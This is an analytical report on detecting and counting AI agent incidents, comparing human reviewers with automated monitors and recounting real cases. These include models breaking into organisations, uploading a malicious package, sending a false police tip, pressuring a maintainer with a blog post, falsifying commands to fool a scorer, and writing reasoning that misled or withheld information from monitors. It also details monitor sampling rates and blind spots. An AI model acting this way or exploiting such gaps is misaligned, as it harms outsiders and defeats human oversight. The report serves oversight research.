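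The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the general finding, with 64 per cent of developers often approving at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the rest. Code review can't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

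Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect much from warnings alone, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

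Some harmful requests look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that the study had 113 participants, who explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

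When a log contains one of these approvals, whoever codes the incident later may conclude that the action was authorised and that no incident occurred. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. An incident form could do this with two fields, one for the approval and one for the approver's later answer to "Did you mean to allow this?"

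### The affected outsider

The owner of a breached system has the strongest reason to complain, but may not know about the breach. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic and its testing partner also did not notice until late July.

The models' methods may help explain this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A login with a guessed password can look much like an employee's login. In the PyPI case, the malicious package ran on a security company's scanner, which installs unfamiliar packages to check them for malware, so another suspicious package would hardly have stood out.

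Two organisations are too few to estimate how often victims notice, and they are a skewed sample because Anthropic found these cases by searching its own records. If a victim had noticed and complained in April, the case would probably have become known some other way.

Outsiders can also detect an event without recognising it as an agent incident. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but nothing suggests that PyPI knew an AI model had uploaded it. The Philadelphia police learned only from Anthropic that an AI model had sent the false murder tip.

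The co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, advises companies to learn how each agent's account normally behaves and to investigate deviations. This should work for agents that a company has authorized and given their own credentials, but it would be less effective against an unauthorized agent using an employee's password.

### The transcript reviewer

A transcript shows failed attempts and written reasoning that neither users nor outsiders normally see. Anthropic found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, only six of which were involved.

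In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents on industrial tasks, human reviewers needed about 8 to 12 minutes per transcript. At ten minutes each, reading 141,006 transcripts would take one person about 23,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Reviewers of a collection that large therefore have to read a sample or use software to select what they read.

Reviewers who read a transcript usually agree on whether the agent completed its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students judged runs by agents that operate ordinary computer applications, and a second student independently judged a 30 per cent sample of the runs for each of three agents. The pairs agreed on 89 to 99 per cent of the sampled runs, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88.

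They agree far less on where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each failure. The 310 pairs of answers compare as follows:

| How close the two answers were | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same step | 40.3% |
| Within five steps, including the same step | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

These were failed tasks, not necessarily incidents, but an investigator faces a similar search. The result is a problem for any coding rule that relies on the earliest failure in a transcript, including the one proposed above for cognitive errors. Such a rule may work for the chair order, which took a handful of steps, but fail on a run with hundreds. The form could instead ask for a range of steps, with evidence for each end.

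#### Why published agreement can look too good

Some studies report higher agreement partly because of how they chose or prepared the cases. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the decisive error in each transcript. The researchers kept only the 86 transcripts on which at least two of them agreed, then measured a multi-rater kappa of 0.67 on those. Filtering this way is reasonable for building a set of reliable test cases, but the kappa leaves out the transcripts on which all three people disagreed.

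Models can also make human reviewers agree more. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent transcripts with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence, then two people checked each failed run and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Some of their agreement may have come from accepting the same suggestions from the model.

Long transcripts are a good practical reason to have a model help human reviewers. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed transcripts averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so a model marked likely errors before one person reviewed each case. The reviewers could reject or move the marks, but they were probably less likely to find errors in passages the model hadn't marked.

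The Hugging Face investigators also left most of the reading to agents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly made errors and were overconfident, and some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A person who read only the agents' summaries would have been misled by their errors.

### Members of the public

The largest collection of complaints described here comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 about scheming and related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation as evidence.

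| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a first model judged potentially relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicate posts | 698 |

A score of 5 requires clear evidence of the behaviour, and an explanation related to scheming must be more plausible than a mundane one. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would reduce the total from 698 incidents to 182, because 516 scored exactly 5.

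Two human reviewers scored 52 posts with a weighted kappa of 0.70. The team had picked a mix of irrelevant posts and examples of each behaviour, so agreement might differ on a random sample. The test covered only the final scoring, so it doesn't measure how many real incidents the search terms and the first model discarded.

The collection has several other biases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that users of X are disproportionately technology professionals, that company developers often can't share transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise strange behaviour. The search favoured dramatic posts because it looked for words about deception or misbehaviour, or for expressions of shock or fear. It could easily have missed a calm complaint that an agent had bought some chairs. Screenshots can also be fake, although the scoring model was instructed to penalise implausible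 ones.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while potentially relevant posts grew only 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that the rise could reflect wider use of agents or changes in what people report, as well as changes in the models. The collection is better evidence that certain kinds of incident happen than of how often they happen. Evidence that they happen is still valuable, because the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these cases.

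In the only incident to score 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Public discussion of Shambaugh's complaint brought together his account and the owner's records, which would otherwise probably have stayed separate.

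### What medicine learned by recording the same events in several ways

Most of the studies above used only one kind of human observer, so they can't show what another kind would have caught. In medicine, *Comparison of methods for detecting medication errors in 36 hospitals and skilled-nursing facilities* (Flynn, Barker and colleagues, 2002) compared three ways of finding errors in the same 2,556 doses. Observers watched staff give each dose and compared it with the prescription, other reviewers read the patients' charts, and the researchers collected the incident reports that staff had filed. A pharmacist independently confirmed 457 errors.

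| Method | Confirmed errors found | Share of the 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% |
| Chart review | 17 | 4% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% |

Most of the errors were minor, which partly explains why staff didn't report them. But physicians judged 35 to be potentially clinically significant, and the incident reports must have missed at least 34 of those. Direct observation cost $4.82 per dose, compared with $0.63 for chart review.

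Charts are more useful when reviewers search them for harm. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested the Global Trigger Tool and reported that adverse events in hospitals "may be ten times greater than previously measured". Reviewers scanned each record for triggers, such as a dose of an antidote, and read further when they found one. Across 795 patient records from three hospitals, three methods together identified 393 adverse events: the trigger tool found 354, indicators calculated from administrative data found 35, and voluntary reports found four.

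The two studies are compatible. A nurse who unknowingly gives the wrong dose will record the right one, so the error doesn't appear in the chart. If the patient becomes ill, the treatment, such as an antidote, does appear, and a reviewer can find it. An agent's summary has the same limitation as the nurse's entry, because it can list only what the agent reports having done. The equivalents of an antidote are refund requests, restored backups and cancelled passwords. A company could search for these every month and have somebody read the surrounding logs.

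The medical ratios don't carry over to agents, so the finding that hospital staff reported one error in 457 doesn't justify multiplying the number of reported agent incidents by several hundred. Every dose can be compared with a written prescription, whereas an agent's limits are often implicit. However, agents are easier to review in one respect, because several people can reread a stored transcript, while nobody can watch the same dose twice.

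### How being watched changes behaviour

Direct observation is reliable only for what happens while the observer is present. Hospitals often send auditors to record whether staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) checked this method against electronic records of dispenser use in a Toronto hospital. Staff used dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The auditors may have recorded every event correctly and still overestimated how often staff usually clean their hands.

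People who supervise agents may change their behaviour in the same way. The testers in Anthropic's approval study knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. They also had no real project at risk, which probably made them less careful. The study doesn't show which effect was stronger.

An agent's prompt or surroundings may suggest that it is being tested. Earlier experiments cited by Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that such cues changed how models behaved. Their own collection includes models that wrongly concluded during ordinary use that they were being tested. Reading a stored transcript can't affect a finished run, but an agent can behave differently during the run if it expects the transcript to be read. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents falsified commands to mislead a scorer that did not exist.

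The hand-hygiene study also suggests checking observations against a record that doesn't depend on an observer's presence. For agents, that could be the log of the system they act on. If unauthorised actions fall during announced reviews and rise again afterwards, the reviews are not measuring normal behaviour.

### Why attention lapses when failures are rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People stop looking sooner when there is rarely anything to find.

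People who approve an agent's commands face a similar task. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall would reflect differences between testers if the faster ones both reached more prompts and read them less carefully.

Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and they catch 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. They would get a dangerous command about every ten working days and stop one about every 200. For almost all of that time, clicking "allow" without reading would seem to work well.

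Asking users for approval less often may therefore produce more scrutiny. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they seem to read them. A prompt can also give people something specific to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review.

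Weapons rarely appear in baggage scans, so airports insert images of fake ones. A company could do the same with harmless copies of dangerous prompts, or hide known incidents among the transcripts it gives to reviewers. This would keep reviewers alert and measure their sensitivity, the share of real incidents they catch. The measurement would hold only for incidents similar to the planted ones, so the company would have to keep changing them.

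### What people still contribute

People often know things that the record leaves out. The office manager knows that she wanted only a price, and a colleague may know that the company is about to move to a smaller office. Without that information, a perfect transcript of the chair order could look like a successful purchase. Developers seem to want agents to draw on this knowledge. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

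Authorisation can depend on details that nobody wrote down. One traveller might welcome a bank lookup that another would find intrusive. A reviewer can work out what the agent knew, but only the traveller can say whether they would have agreed to the lookup. It therefore makes sense to ask users whether they wanted an action and have somebody with the logs determine its cause.

People can also recognise harms that are not on any list. A monitor set to look for deleted files and stolen passwords might not have flagged the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because publishing a blog post is an ordinary action. Shambaugh understood the post as an attempt to pressure him into accepting the code.

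People who approve an agent's actions will be reluctant to share what they know if it will be used against them. A company could waive penalties, as the aviation programme does, for developers who promptly report that they wrongly clicked "allow". It would then learn which prompts people misread.

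## What automated monitors catch and miss

A company that runs thousands of agents produces more transcripts than people can read at ten minutes each, so developers use automated monitors for most of the first review. Some monitors can also stop an action before it does any harm, which is impossible for someone reading the transcript a week later.

### The usual pipeline

Developers usually run cheap checks on everything and expensive checks only on what the cheap ones flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a pipeline of this kind for the company's coding agent. Applied to the purchasing agent, it would work roughly like this:

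1. Fixed rules let plainly harmless actions through. Reading the supplier's page changes nothing, so the agent can go ahead.
2. A fast model gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Its instructions are to block when in doubt, so it stops the order form.
3. A slower model, which reasons before it answers, re-examines whatever the fast one stopped. The manager asked only for a price, so it confirms the block.
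4. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

The fixed rules can create a gap in monitoring, because actions they allow never reach the models. Many users had written rules broad enough to permit almost any command, so auto mode ignores those rules while it is running.

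Auto mode is a live monitor, which checks an action before the agent takes it. An offline monitor reads the log afterwards, so it can't prevent the first harm, but it has more time to analyze the run and can use its outcome. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a live monitor for agents that probe their test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

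Moving from offline to live monitoring also changes the incident record. If the purchasing agent submits the order and an offline monitor finds it that night, the company has an incident, but if a live monitor blocks the order, it has at most a near miss. The company's incident count could therefore fall even if its agents attempt the same things.

Offline monitors often read only part of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post analysing the company's document of that name, lists the sampling rates for internal use. One monitor read all the output that included extended reasoning from common agent software. Another read 25 per cent of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 per cent of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02 per cent of the rest. If a monitor reads 0.2 per cent of the traffic and catches 95 per cent of the incidents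 it reads, it catches only about one incident in 500. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use, so these rates have probably risen.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three measures describe how well a monitor separates incidents from harmless runs. Sensitivity is the share of real incidents it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless runs it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are real incidents.

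Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month, and ten of them contain an incident. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, so it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless runs. On average, the month would look like this:

| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1,009.5 |
| Monitor passes | 0.5 | 98,990 | 98,990.5 |
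| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses only one incident every two months. But its precision is 9.5 / 1,009.5, or 0.94 per cent, so more than 99 flags in 100 are false alarms. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, to read them all and find nine or ten incidents.

The low precision comes from the rarity of incidents. With the same monitor and more incidents, it rises steeply:

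| Incidents in 100,000 runs | Real incidents flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A developer that tested a monitor on equal numbers of incidents and harmless runs would measure a precision of 99 per cent. That figure would be correct for the test, but it wouldn't help the developer plan how many reviewers to hire. The score that OpenAI uses in its monitoring research has a related limitation. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it as sensitivity multiplied by specificity, so the monitor in this example would get a high score of 0.94 whether incidents were rare or common.

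#### What a second stage changes

Anthropic's auto mode uses a slower model to check actions that a fast model has blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast model alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But it also released some dangerous actions that the fast model had rightly stopped, raising the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

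In other words, the slower model kept about 89 per cent of the correct blocks and 5 per cent of the false ones. If a second stage did equally well on the 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14% |
| Reading time at ten minutes a flag | 168 hours | 10 hours |

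The company misses one more incident a month and saves about 158 hours of reading. Most companies would accept that trade, since they could never have read a thousand flags properly. It is a bad trade if the missed incident might be catastrophic. A company could keep the stricter first stage for agents with access to payments or production systems.

The second stage may also make the human reviewers more reliable. As the baggage-scan experiment showed, people tend to miss rare items when searching for them. A reviewer who sees 99 false alarms for every real incident will probably start to dismiss flags too quickly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' flags as false positives. Those flags concerned faulty training environments, not deployed agents, but the reviewers' job was similar.

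#### Actions and runs

Auto mode's error rates are per action, while the example above counts whole runs. If auto mode checks 200 harmless actions in a run and has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55 per cent. This is why auto mode lets an agent try another approach after a block instead of ending the session. Anyone comparing two monitors needs to know whether their false-alarm rates are per action or per run.

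### How monitors do against human labels

Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The miss rate may well be higher among all such actions, because the sample leaves out those that nobody noticed.

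In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the monitor's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits.

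Other tests of auto mode gave different results. It let through 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, and 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. Sensitivity therefore depends on the cases as well as the monitor. The invented attempts may have been easier to catch because users rarely want to send secrets to an outsider, but often want to delete old files.

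The reference labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor judged whether an agent had obtained the confirmation it needed before acting. It reports that most of the apparent misses reviewed by hand were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the labels. In some, the two disagreed about which file operation needed confirmation. In others, the user approved the action in a later message that the monitor could not see. Counting these cases as errors understates the monitor's accuracy, but correcting only the labels that make it look bad would overstate its accuracy.

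### Whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning

Some monitors check only an agent's actions, while others also check its written reasoning. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that an agent can't argue its way past the check, and it withholds the outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

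If a manager asks an agent to cancel "my order" and the agent cancels order 4417, a monitor that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, however, adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching actions that went too far. When shown only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked others that users had plainly requested.

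#### Anthropic's replay of its own incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. None of these monitors had been running at the time. The results were:

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop customers using Claude for attacks | Blocks the run | Blocks the run | Blocks the run |
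| Auto-mode classifier | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% | Denies 7% |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions; likely misses the incident | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the run, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It also reports that the live blocking monitors it built after the incidents "reliably" catch the behaviour, but gives no rate. Since it built them with these incidents in mind, their performance on this behaviour is weak evidence of how they would handle a different kind of incident.

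The cyber classifiers' perfect result is less impressive than it looks because they detect hacking in general, not just hacking that goes beyond an agent's task. They triggered almost immediately, probably because the prompt described an offensive security exercise, and would presumably have blocked an agent that stayed within the exercise. Even when judging only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they would flag too much.

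The offline monitor's miss is more worrying because the record contained enough evidence of misconduct, but the monitor gave more weight to the agent's account of it. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic showed the same monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

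The internal research model's tool calls and their outputs raised no flags. The monitor caught the run only after the model had identified the harm and written about it, so removing the reasoning would not have helped. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to see from the transcript alone. The three incidents show that either kind of monitor can miss an incident that the other catches, but they are too few to show which kind is better.

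A monitor that reads the agent's explanations can run alongside one that doesn't, with a person reviewing anything either flags. This limits the influence of a misleading explanation, because the explanation can't cancel a flag from the second monitor. If each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate could be as high as 2 per cent, so the company would have up to twice as many false alarms to check.

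#### OpenAI's finding that reasoning had become less informative

A monitor that relies on written reasoning works only if agents write down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers had each model perform tasks and had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Some monitors saw only the reasoning, some saw only the actions and outputs, and some saw everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, and those that saw everything generally did too. Monitors that saw only the actions and outputs did better on Astra.

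Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly so, and the gap mostly closed when the researchers compared passages of similar length. A few tests still showed a gap at similar lengths. In one, a planted influence had shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. These tests did not ask Astra to hide anything, and OpenAI does not treat the result as proof of deliberate concealment.

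The improvement for monitors that saw only actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that could read reasoning still did substantially better across OpenAI's tests than those that saw only actions. This is compatible with Anthropic's replay, where removing the reasoning helped in the worst case, because reasoning can be useful on average and still mislead a monitor when the agent's own account is biased.

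#### How this affects comparisons between agents

The decline makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had each model produce the next turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at the second-highest severity level or above. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned.

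But the grading relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's, the real numbers would be nearly the same, at about 91 and 85. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual detection rates. Tests based on actions suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. When the researchers planted a message board containing unauthorised instructions, Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Still, a fall in flags from one agent to another is weak evidence of better behaviour unless the monitor is about equally sensitive to both.

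### Treating a monitor as a rater

A monitor makes the same kind of judgement as a human coder, so an organisation should test it in the same ways.

A monitor that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript, particularly at a high temperature setting. A company can measure this by running the monitor several times on the same transcripts. If the monitor flags a borderline transcript half the time, five independent passes would flag it at least once 97 per cent of the time, but more passes would also produce more false alarms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often these monitors repeat a verdict.

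Developers keep updating their monitors, and each update can change the incident count. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If 1,000 such attacks happened every year, the old version would record 880 and the new one 930. A reader of the totals might wrongly conclude that attacks had increased by almost 6 per cent.

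On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Because the two versions find partly different cases, a company can't correct its old totals by multiplying them by a fixed factor. It could run both versions on the same traffic for a month, publish the overlap, and keep a fixed set of old transcripts for testing every later version. Even then, totals from different periods wouldn't be fully comparable, since a new agent may be harder for an unchanged monitor to read.

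Results are more credible if they barely change when another company's model does the judging. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check chat replies from 26 models for socially harmful behaviour, such as flattery or failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Switching the judge to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the models' ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

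This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the judges agreed on individual replies. Suppose one judge finds violations in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of three models' replies, and another finds them in 20, 40 and 60 per cent. Both judges rank the models the same way, although the second finds twice as many violations. An incident database needs a stricter test, because its judges must agree on individual cases and totals. The study covered conversations, not agents taking actions.

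#### Why two similar monitors are weak evidence

Two monitors that share training data, instructions or an underlying model may make the same mistakes. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, although the second adds little information. Consider two monitors that each miss ten of 100 incidents:

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the incident | 81 | 90 |
| Only one catches it | 18 | 0 |
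| Both miss it | 1 | 10 |
| Agreement | 82% | 100% |

The pair with identical errors agrees more often, but together they miss ten times as many incidents as the other pair. High agreement is reassuring only if there is another reason to think their errors are unrelated.

Even a person and an automated monitor can miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the human testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 per cent of those it let through (6 of 116). If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943.

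Errors can also come from what monitors read. In the PyPI replay, the first-stage monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the same company as the agent. That relationship alone doesn't explain the miss, because the same monitor flagged half of the actions once it no longer saw the agent's reasoning. A model from another company might have made the same mistake if it had read the same misleading reasoning, but Anthropic does not report trying one. The federal recommendation to cross-check with models from another family is sensible, but a second monitor would be more independent if it also read a different record, such as the supplier's server log.

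### People and monitors compared

| | People | Monitors | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can read a small sample | Can check every action, though developers often sample | Anthropic's sampling rates; about 50 runs a week reach its human reviewers |
| Consistency | Attention falls with repetition | Steady over a session, but may change with a new version | Both, on planted commands; not how often these monitors repeat a verdict |
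| Context | May know what the user wanted | Have only the record they receive | Reasons for some monitor misses; no direct comparison |
| Cost | Minutes of skilled work per transcript | Computing power on every check | Human reading time; no comparison at equal accuracy |
| Under pressure | Tired or hurried people approve too much | Misleading explanations and deliberate attacks cause misses | Each separately, but not on the same incidents |

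The study of planted commands is the most direct comparison of the testers and the classifier. Unlike the testers, the classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. The study provides little evidence about how well an investigator would do with an afternoon to read one transcript. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

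Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because automated systems both selected and graded the sessions. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

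It is harder to compare how well monitors and people use context, because both depend on what they are shown. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction appears to the subagent's monitor as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction at the moment of delegation, when the monitor can still compare it with the original request. A person could also notice a mismatch between the instruction and the request, but only if they were given both conversations.

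Monitors may be cheaper per transcript, but checking every transcript is expensive. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Anthropic uses a fast first stage largely to avoid careful reasoning about every routine command.

A monitor can catch a failure only if the company gives it a signal that reveals the failure. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known monitor would have caught if it had been installed. She classes 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through complaints, audits or other manual reviews. The figure probably overstates how often monitoring fails, because a problem that a monitor stops within minutes rarely becomes public.

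A fairer comparison would give human reviewers and monitors the same full-length transcripts, with a few known incidents among thousands of harmless runs. It would then check both sets of findings against the logs of the systems the agents acted on.

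## Counting incidents as they happen and counting them afterwards

An organisation can count incidents prospectively, recording them as they occur under rules fixed in advance, or retrospectively, by searching existing records. For example, the company whose agent bought forty chairs could have its staff log every unrequested order from 1 January, or it could wait until December and search the year's transcripts and invoices.

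### Five choices behind a total

Both designs require the same five choices. The case definition sets out which events qualify. The sampling frame is the full set of runs or records the count should cover. The unit is whatever adds one to the total, such as an order or a run. The search rule determines which records someone examines, and how. The denominator is the number the company divides the total by to get a rate.

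| Choice | Prospective count | Retrospective count |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Any order nobody requested, as defined on 1 January | The same, though searchers may revise it once they see the cases |
| Sampling frame | Every purchasing run from 1 January | Every purchasing run whose transcript still exists |
| Unit | One order | One order |
| Search rule | Staff log the orders they notice, and a monitor checks each payment | A model looks for order numbers in the transcripts, and a person checks the matches |
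| Denominator | Runs started | Transcripts searched |

The denominators can differ a lot. Suppose the agents completed 20,000 runs, 12,000 transcripts survive, and a search of those finds 24 unrequested orders. The rate is 24 in 12,000, or 0.2 per cent. Dividing by all 20,000 runs would give 0.12 per cent, but that would assume the 8,000 deleted transcripts contained no incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes most of these choices explicit: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The chair company might ask, "Among price enquiries that go to an agent with a payment account, how many end in an unrequested order each month?" The researchers also look at partial matches, such as an agent that signed up for an unrequested free trial. If these greatly outnumber the full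 matches, the question may be too narrow.

### What each design misses

A prospective count misses events that nobody defined as incidents or that nobody noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered both problems in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which agents had open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. AISI did not monitor the runs for actions outside the exercise.

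On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff traced the data to a run in which an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They stopped the exercise within an hour, searched all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them, the earliest on 25 July. The alert had led them to only one of the ten. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might not have recorded any incidents that week.

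A case definition limited to sandbox escapes would also have missed these events, because none of the agents broke out of its sandbox. Staff may also see an incident and not recognise it as one. According to Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that an internal team saw its agents' unauthorised messages as early as late May but did not escalate their significance.

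A retrospective count can apply a new definition to old events, which helps when agents do things that nobody predicted. But it can find only incidents in records that somebody kept and then searched. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes the same point about logs that no one queries, and adds that the party that caused an incident may hold the main evidence and may not look at it without a push from outside. That describes Anthropic, which began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It fits Hugging Face less well, because that company found the intrusion in its own data.

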